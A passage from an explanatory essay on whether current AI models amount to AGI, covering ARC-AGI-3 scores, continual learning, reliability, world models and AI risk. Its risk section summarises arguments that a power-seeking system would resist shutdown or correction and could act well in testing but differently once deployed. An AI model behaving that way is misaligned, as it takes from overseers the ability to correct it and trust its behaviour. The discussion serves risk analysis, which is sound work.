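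The gap between the columns comes mainly from memory. In the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it chooses to write. A person playing this way would have a notebook, but would forget after every move why they had made it. The provider's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long session instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With these features, Sol solved all six levels.

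ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move. In the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum, although, oddly, it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off. With OpenAI's features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 96.7% score was with reasoning effort set to "none". There should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve in that run, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

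### Which score to compare with people

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because every model is tested the same way. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses were different. On the standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The second harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because ARC Prize's human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and nobody would regard that as outside help. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

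Some harnesses help a model in ways that make the comparison meaningless. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that its harness had been written for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had in effect solved the first game themselves. Chollet accepts general features that any customer can use, but not features that were designed for the test or contain knowledge of its format. OpenAI's memory features meet this standard, so Astra's 99.9% is a real result for the system as a whole.

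Using OpenAI's features at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra also took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. This comparison does not account for cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

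The model's notes suggest it was working out rules instead of guessing. In one game it wrote lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a shorthand it made up for lengthening and shortening coloured mechanisms in the right order. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve the maze, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened.

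### Whether the skill extends to other unfamiliar games

Developers have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since March, so they could have trained later models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a test of this possibility using Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

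Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on the same genre of game, though his test can't show what Anthropic used and doesn't cover Astra. The test suggests that part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from improvement at one kind of puzzle.

The public ARC Prize competition gives another reason for caution. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. The runners-up finished only 1.4 points behind, according to their press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). DeepSeek's general-purpose V4.1 Flash has 5.81% on ARC Prize's list. The contest and the list use different conditions, so the exact difference is not very informative. Still, teams that build a system specifically for these games can evidently do well at them, as DeepMind did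 with AlphaZero and board games.

The same DeepSeek model scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier tests, which use static puzzles that Chollet also meant to be unfamiliar. A model can therefore become good at one kind of unfamiliar problem and remain poor at another. ARC Prize says that the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

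### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, appeared in February 2026, before any model had scored 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The four researchers work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the article at length, and other philosophers reply in the comments.

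Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic. We infer other people's intelligence from what they say and which problems they solve. No single test is conclusive, but evidence accumulates. Language models now hold conversations, pass expert examinations and solve hard problems, which is more than we require of most people before we call them intelligent. Chen and colleagues conclude that if we apply the same standard to people and models, the models have general intelligence.

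The argument that current models have general intelligence is an inference to the best explanation. General intelligence would explain why one system does so many different things well, as it does in people. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case against other explanations.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. A table that stored an answer to every possible question would pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. No such table could exist, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't affect his point. He is right, but good answers can still be evidence of intelligence if intelligence is the best explanation for them. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can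 give good answers without being impossibly large, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

His stronger point is that an inference should take account of everything we know, including how the answers came about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of generally intelligent candidates would pass a certain exam, and that we start out giving a candidate a 50% chance of being generally intelligent. If only 1% of the others would pass, a pass raises our confidence to 99%. If intensive training on past papers would let half of the others pass, a pass raises it to only 64%. Identical answers from a human and a model can therefore be evidence of different strength.

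We credit people with general intelligence on little evidence because human abilities tend to occur together. Almost anyone who can do calculus and write a good essay can also remember tomorrow what they learned today. In the table of domain scores, however, GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing memories.

Chen and colleagues could answer that they rely on many tests. A hundred results would be overwhelming evidence if they were independent. But they are much weaker evidence if broad training data can explain all of them, and developers deliberately train models for many of these tests at once.

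### Objections to the models' intelligence, and the replies

The *Nature* article answers a series of objections, including these:

- **Models have no picture of the world.** Chen and colleagues say that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, and language models can answer such questions. Ali Hasan comments that this conflicts with John Searle's famous argument that a system could give all the right answers without understanding them, which they don't address.
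- **Models don't act on their own.** They agree that models mostly wait for a user to set a task, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and adapting to pursue them, and that the oracle comparison does nothing to show otherwise.
- **Models have no bodies.** People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, they reply, so demanding a body is a bias towards humans. Daniel Story notes that they had defined AGI by the tasks humans can do. If some of those involve controlling a body, the alien may be intelligent without having general intelligence in their sense.
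- **Models need far more data than children.** They answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi thinks the difference is too large to dismiss in this way, and suggests that a child recognises patterns while a model relies on sheer quantity.
- **Models make things up.** People have false memories too, they say, and often assert them with confidence. Another commenter replies that a human professor can usually say which of their answers are shaky.

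Their chess comparison holds if AGI is a level of skill, because then the time it took to acquire the skill doesn't matter. But Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, so by his definition the player who became a master in one year would be more intelligent than the one who took longer, other things being equal. The reply therefore works only for someone who has already rejected his definition.

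Kenny Easwaran questions Chen and colleagues' starting assumption that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has it, which is close to LeCun's position. Martin Peterson, by contrast, found their article fairly convincing.

### The claims made for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious when he introduced Astra in September, saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He expected people to eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer and pointed to ARC-AGI-3. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, but he is not a neutral judge because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

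ARC Prize was enthusiastic about the result, and its president, Greg Kamradt, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached human parity on the test. But ARC Prize writes in its own analysis that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and that it had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence. He said he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that AGI has no definition stable enough to judge the claim by.

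Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, also disputed that Astra is AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that month in *AGI has arrived*. Marcus co-wrote Hendrycks's definition of AGI, under which one test can establish little. ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 points out of 10, so full marks in that area would raise its total from 57% to 60%.

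Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that OpenAI changed some of Astra's published figures around the launch. Its ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists and 99.9% on the final page. Two Stanford researchers suspected OpenAI of rerunning tests to get the best number. There may be a simpler explanation, because ARC Prize's results include both scores, 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at the "high" setting. OpenAI seems to have picked the best of several settings, which made little difference in this case.

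Astra's record on ordinary work is less impressive. The independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked it well below its predecessor, Sol, on a test of tasks from 44 occupations, and by OpenAI's own figures it scored 41.4% on a test of business jobs that involve several applications. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the test of professional tasks that bears most directly on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. That is one person's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

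### Disagreements about facts and about words

Two people disagree about the facts if they expect different results from the same test. If they expect the same results and still disagree about whether a model is AGI, they are using the term differently.

Walsh's prediction is about facts, and anyone can test it by giving Astra a list of things that eight-year-olds do. The claim that professors know which of their answers are shaky and models don't is also about facts. Researchers can test it by asking both how confident they are and comparing that with how often they are right. But Maudlin and Chen could agree about every answer a model will ever give and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Similarly, Conner and Chen disagree about whether general intelligence requires models to do more unprompted, not about how much today's models do.

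The dispute over harnesses is partly about definitions. ARC Prize and OpenAI agree that Astra scores 62.7% alone and 99.9% with its usual memory features, but they disagree about whether the name "Astra" includes those features.

Once someone chooses a definition, most of what remains is a matter of fact, and often nobody has collected the facts:

| Standard for AGI | Evidence so far | What is missing |
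|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Mixed results on tests of office work | Comparisons with workers across most occupations |
| Full marks in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 at 57%, with 0 for memory storage | Scores for newer models |
| At or above the human median in ten faculties (a profile from Burnell and colleagues) | None | Most of the tests, and the human sample |
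| Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Human-level efficiency in one family of games | Other kinds of skill, especially open-ended ones |
| Does almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Strong results on many exams and problems | Agreement on which tasks count, and how many are "almost all" |

Chen and colleagues set the easiest of these standards to meet, because they allow some gaps and treat slow learning as irrelevant. Someone could accept their conclusion and still expect a current model to fail as a trainee in an accounts department, because the job depends on remembering last week's corrections.

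## What models still lack and whether it needs new methods

Continual learning, which the accounts trainee would need, is one of the first abilities people name as missing from language models. They also often mention learning from few examples, staying reliable through long tasks, and understanding the physical world. The research claim is right about any of these abilities that better versions of today's methods can't provide.

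### Why training on new data erases old knowledge

Training a model on each day's experience would let it learn from its work, but could also make it worse at other tasks. The model uses the same weights for every task, and training on new data reduces only the errors on that data.

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, both set to 5, and answers an old task correctly when a + b = 10. A new task requires a = 9. The model could do both tasks if a rose to 9 and b fell to 1. But b has no effect on the new task, so training on the new data raises a to 9 and leaves b at 5. The model's answer to the old task is then 14, which is wrong.

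Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a small language model four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with only the last three digits kept. As it learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. They then tried replay. Before each new task, they saved a copy of the model, had the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks, and trained on those as well. The loss became

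L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

where λ sets how much the old examples count. With replay, the model learned all four tasks and forgot none of them. In the two-weight example, replay would restore the requirement that a + b = 10, and training would move b to 1.

Replay traditionally needed stored data from earlier tasks, which is impractical for a model trained on much of the Internet. Using text the model generates itself removes the need for that data. Marek and colleagues used this approach to train a Llama model with a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and the model kept almost all of its general knowledge.

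A model also needs room for what it learns. If a third task in the example required b = 5, no pair of weights would satisfy all three. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, and Marek and colleagues trained a very small model on so much text that it had little room left. Even with replay, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Larger models trained on less text per weight have more room left. But a billion weights is small by current standards, so it is still unclear whether replay would protect a leading model through months of daily updates.

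The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training a model to imitate given answers, even when both reach the same score on the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same in Llama and Qwen models, and traced it to the model learning from its own attempts. The model was already fairly likely to produce those answers, so reinforcing them disturbs less of what it knows. This fits the earlier experiment in which a model that imitated mathematics solutions became much worse at following instructions. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. That paper examines only one model, so the tradeoff may not hold for others.

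None of this makes it easy for a model to learn from a single remark. If a user says "always put the invoice date first", the model has only one sentence to train on, and training on it repeatedly can damage everything else the model has learned. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to update only a few selected entries in a memory built into the model. The model learned more facts and forgot less than with ordinary training.

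### How far stored notes can go

Developers usually leave the model's weights unchanged and store its experience outside them. They can put the whole history in the prompt, or use compaction to shorten the older parts. A model can also write notes to a file, or the harness can retrieve passages that seem relevant from a store of past work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system could learn indefinitely this way without changing its base model, but concedes that current agents can't reliably improve over long deployments.

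Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 no points for storing memories, call the reliance on long prompts a "contortion" that hides this weakness. They expect long prompts to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of context. A trainee who reads and hears 50,000 words a day would fill a million-token prompt in about three working weeks.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much the workarounds help. They gave each system a series of related problems, once with its memory and once starting fresh each time, and calculated

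gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that improved from 40 to 55 out of 100 would have a gain of 25%. In one series, the system answered 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, some of which changed halfway through. It scored higher when it needed fewer exploratory searches.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt had the largest average gain across six kinds of work, 25.4%. With notes, it gained 18.2%. A retrieval system gave GPT-5.4 the same gain as the full history, about 20%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes, so the results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that a plain history beats dedicated memory systems. A more consistent problem was that systems failed to correct early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them. The models date from spring 2026, so newer ones may do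 better.

Notes can interfere with one another much as weight updates do. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* that an instruction learned from one family of programming repairs could hurt performance on others. In their tests on reordered task sequences, an agent with one shared memory did slightly worse than an agent that never updated its memory. Filing the notes by task type fixed this.

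A trainee should also get better at work they haven't met before. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, tested this with puzzles based on ARC-AGI-1. A system worked through 200 puzzles that followed 25 rules, and each rule came back several times with new puzzles. It paid one point for each wrong answer or worked example, and 16 if it failed. The researchers then stopped it learning and measured how much it saved compared with a copy that had kept nothing:

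| What the system kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples (Qwen3.5-9B) | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule (Qwen3.5-9B) | 65% | 3% |
| Notes, with expert guidance (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 74% | 7% |
| Changes to its weights (Qwen3.5-9B) | 57% | 29% |

Only the last system's saving on new rules was clearly above zero. Notes and programs recorded how to solve particular puzzles, whereas training the weights made the model better at solving puzzles.

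However, Qwen was trained to imitate the stronger GLM, which had expert guidance. Training failed when Lenton and colleagues tried reinforcement learning or had Qwen learn from its own outputs. Their result shows that, at least in small models, weights can hold a general skill that notes fail to convey, but not that a system can acquire such a skill from its own experience.

Of the abilities that models still lack, continual learning is the most likely to need a new method. Its components already exist, such as replay, selective updates and reinforcement learning, but none of these studies combines them in a leading model that keeps improving at its job for months. Combining them might take ordinary engineering or a new idea.

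### Learning from few examples

Training has to change the weights in small steps, because a step large enough to fit one example perfectly would worsen the fit to others. Models therefore need enormous amounts of data. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by the age of thirteen.

In-context learning is the workaround, and it is much faster. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, tested it on 20 text games with rules that nobody could guess from general knowledge. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Models and people played each game five or ten times, and the models could keep records between attempts. Some of the results were:

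| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |
| Top human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Top five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |

The top human beat every model's best score, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but Opus 5.5 had a higher average, and its best score beat that of the top five people taken together. The human results include only the most successful players, so an ordinary person would presumably score lower. Still, these players explored more varied strategies than the models and recovered from setbacks more often.

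The models' improvement depended on their records. In a simpler setup, Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points between its early and late attempts when it could reread its earlier games, and 0.3 when it couldn't. Some failures had little to do with learning the rules. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, but assigned the rooms so carelessly that a later guest had nowhere safe to stay.

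The remaining gap between models and people looks like a matter of degree for anything a person can learn in an afternoon. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3, once it had a good memory of the game, also suggests this. But a surgeon or a violinist practises for thousands of hours, and no prompt can hold that much experience, so a model learning at that scale would again face the problem of updating its weights.

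### Reliability over long tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures reliability with time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

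In November 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes for 80%. The same curve gives about 7 minutes for 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, had a much shorter 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Someone choosing a model for work that has to be right could reasonably have preferred GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

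Long tasks are hard partly because they offer more chances to make mistakes. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. The actual figure is less than a third of that, so the model must have failed at some short tasks too. Its unreliability seems to come from uneven abilities as well as from mistakes that accumulate over long tasks.

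METR's latest time-horizon estimates are unstable because few of its tasks are long enough to show where the newest models start to fail. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For example, if a model were judged on five 20-hour tasks alone, using a curve shaped like Opus 4.5's, its estimated horizon would be 40 hours if it solved three of them and over 200 hours if it solved four.

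The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests longer office assignments. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five linked jobs, and a system must pass each job to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of all the jobs with one try at each, and 47.7% when it could revise failed work after feedback. Even with feedback, it completed only 23.3% of the tasks.

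The designers present this as evidence of weak continual learning, but ordinary unreliability would produce almost the same scores. A system that learned nothing but passed each job it reached 75% of the time would finish 24% of the ladders and pass 46% of the jobs. The designers acknowledge that they would need a further test, with the system's memory wiped between tasks, to isolate what it had learned from earlier ones.

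The marking is also strict, because the system must meet every requirement of a job, and jobs have about 27 on average. A system that met each requirement independently 99% of the time would pass 76% of jobs, and at 95% it would pass 25%. Meeting each requirement slightly more reliably could therefore produce a large rise in completed jobs. Some of the failures may also be grading errors, since the AI grader disagreed with people on about 3% of individual requirements.

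So far, reliability looks like a matter of degree. METR's 50% horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 nine months later, and both are language models trained in broadly the same way. It is less clear whether the same methods will get models to 99% reliability on long tasks, because METR has too few tasks to measure that level well.

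### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun's main objection to language models concerns the world outside text. He argues that these models have succeeded "because language is easy" (reported in Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). They can pass the bar exam, he said, but there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere in all conditions.

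Text is easier to predict than video in one sense, because the next token comes from a limited set, while a video has too many possible next frames to list. A network that has to predict the exact pixels wastes capacity on details such as the movement of leaves, and tends to produce a blurred average of the possible frames.

LeCun's alternative is a world model that predicts a compressed description of what will happen, such as where a cup will be, and ignores unpredictable detail. A robot can use these predictions to compare several actions and choose the best one. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, expect such models to let a system plan for tasks it has never practised. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, is an early example. After training on over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in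 laboratories that were not in its training data.

This shows that the approach works on simple tasks, but not that other models can't learn the same things. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis says that Google's video generator Veo 3 has learned some intuitive physics from videos, including how liquids flow. LeCun also claims, too strongly, that today's systems can't predict the consequences of their actions. Astra's model of the patrols in an ARC-AGI-3 game is a counterexample, though a game with fixed rules is much simpler than a kitchen.

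Good measurements are scarce. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 half marks for perceiving images and none for visual reasoning, which includes working out how a shape would look rotated or folded. In the autumn of 2026, several teams tested Astra as a robot controller, and *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compares several models in that role. Robots are the right test of LeCun's claim, provided that the homes and objects are new to the model.

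Developers can work around the weakness by connecting a language model to a separate robot controller or a physics simulator. How much the weakness matters depends on the definition of AGI. The definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out physical skill, so a system could meet it without being able to load a dishwasher, though it would still need to reason about what it saw.

### The case for a new basis

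LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. He had left Meta two months earlier and founded AMI Labs to build world models from video. Alliancy, a French magazine, reported in September that he still considered language models "not a viable path".

Gary Marcus points to a different weakness. In the 1990s he trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. People who see such examples assume that the rule is to copy the number, and they apply it to odd numbers too. The network got the last digit of odd numbers wrong because it had never seen a 1 there. Marcus concluded that neural networks don't reliably learn rules that hold beyond their examples, and that AI also needs components that handle symbols by explicit rules.

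Today's models can write and run programs, which follow rules exactly. Marcus counts this as support for his view, since programs are symbolic components. This ability also shows that developers could add such a component without replacing the language model.

### The case for building on language models

Hassabis thinks foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Gemini) will certainly form the backbone of AGI. He calls it an "open empirical question" whether making them larger will be enough. According to Kahn, he thinks "one or two more breakthroughs" may be necessary and lists gaps in continual learning, long-term memory, learning from a few examples, reasoning, and planning.

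He also wants consistency and originality. A model that solves olympiad problems can still fail at elementary mathematics when someone rewords the question. As a test of originality, he suggests training a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Very few people would pass it, so the test suits his definition of AGI, which includes the highest levels of human creativity, better than it suits a definition based on one educated adult.

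Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made much bolder forecasts at Davos. He said that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two years. That timetable leaves little time to develop fundamentally new methods, which implies that existing methods and engineering will produce most of the remaining progress.

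Even if Hassabis is right that breakthroughs are needed, they could come from work on today's models rather than from a separate field of research. Researchers developed self-generated replay on language models, and it depends on the models' ability to generate text. Work on today's models could therefore bring AGI nearer, contrary to the claim that it does not. LeCun thinks a new method would not be enough, because developers have to build on something other than today's models.

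### What each view predicts by the end of 2028

Only Amodei's forecasts have deadlines within the next two years. The other predictions here follow from the reasons that each side gives:

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are the wrong basis (LeCun, Marcus) | They stay unreliable in unfamiliar settings, and systems built on world models or explicit rules overtake them | A language model controls robots well in homes it has never seen, after little extra training |
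| A few breakthroughs are needed (Hassabis) | Larger models still learn poorly from experience until someone adds a clearly new method | Learning from experience improves steadily without one |
| Existing methods and engineering are enough (Amodei) | Models take over software development by January 2027 and do Nobel-level research by January 2028 | Gains from experience stall despite better memory systems and more training |

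If Amodei misses his deadlines, that will count against his timing more than against his methods, which might just need longer. Measurements of continual learning are the most useful to watch, because the second and third views directly disagree about them. A good test would give a system several months of real work, then compare it with a copy that had kept nothing from that work, using tasks new to both.

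Some outcomes would let every side claim to be right. Suppose a company releases a household robot in 2028 that combines a language model, a world model trained on video, and weights that update every night. LeCun could credit the world model, Hassabis the nightly weight updates, and Amodei the engineering. Researchers could learn more by removing one part at a time. If the robot could still plan and learn with a much smaller language model, LeCun would have the better case.

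## Which dangers depend on general intelligence

A model that can't learn a job over several months may still be able to break into a company's computers. Lacking an ability prevents a model from causing only the harms that require that ability. To judge the danger claim, that certain harms cannot occur before AGI exists, we need to know which abilities each harm requires, at what level, and how many of them a model must have together.

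### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes one of the most detailed cases that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith, a philosopher, is concerned with systems that meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
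- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

By these definitions, AlphaZero plans, because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. But it has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes a good business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it uses the plan to pursue an objective.

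The danger arises because power is useful for almost any objective. A system whose objective is to finish a project by Friday has a reason to avoid being switched off on Thursday. If its developers gave it the wrong objective, it has the same reason to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

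Carlsmith doesn't think a system has to be AGI to meet his conditions. Advanced capability covers only "some set of tasks", and many smaller systems working together can supply it. But he sets the level of capability very high. A system that matched the median person in every cognitive faculty would be AGI by some definitions, but it would not outperform the best humans at anything. A system that surpassed every human hacker and strategist could meet his conditions and still fall short of AGI because of poor vision. Carlsmith hasn't heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that there is one.

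*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument and adds a precondition, situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Such a system could behave well while its developers were testing it and differently afterwards.

### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, that different capabilities make different severe harms possible, so no single capability level marks the point where the risks begin. They consider "Exceptional AGI", the 99th-percentile level on the company's grid, but only as an illustration.

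AI companies start with a harm and work out how someone could cause it and which abilities a model would have to contribute. They then test the model for those abilities. If it scores above a set threshold, they restrict access to it and protect its weights from theft.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) also sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in the first category if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model could cross either threshold without being AGI.

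### Help with biological weapons

Some of the danger in biology comes from narrow AI. The genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 learned from DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used them to design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses don't infect people, but the work shows that a model can help design a new virus even if it can't write ordinary text.

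A design is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask for or how to make it. General-purpose models could increase the number of people who know both. To do so, the models would need a fairly broad set of skills within one field: explaining procedures, interpreting genetic data, looking at photographs of cells, and working out why an experiment had failed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such help affected novices' laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants knew the goals but had to find the methods themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the Internet alone and 77 to use both the Internet and the leading models from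 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

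So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

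Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by watching and doing. If so, better models might not help much. A team from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND read the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another explanation (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

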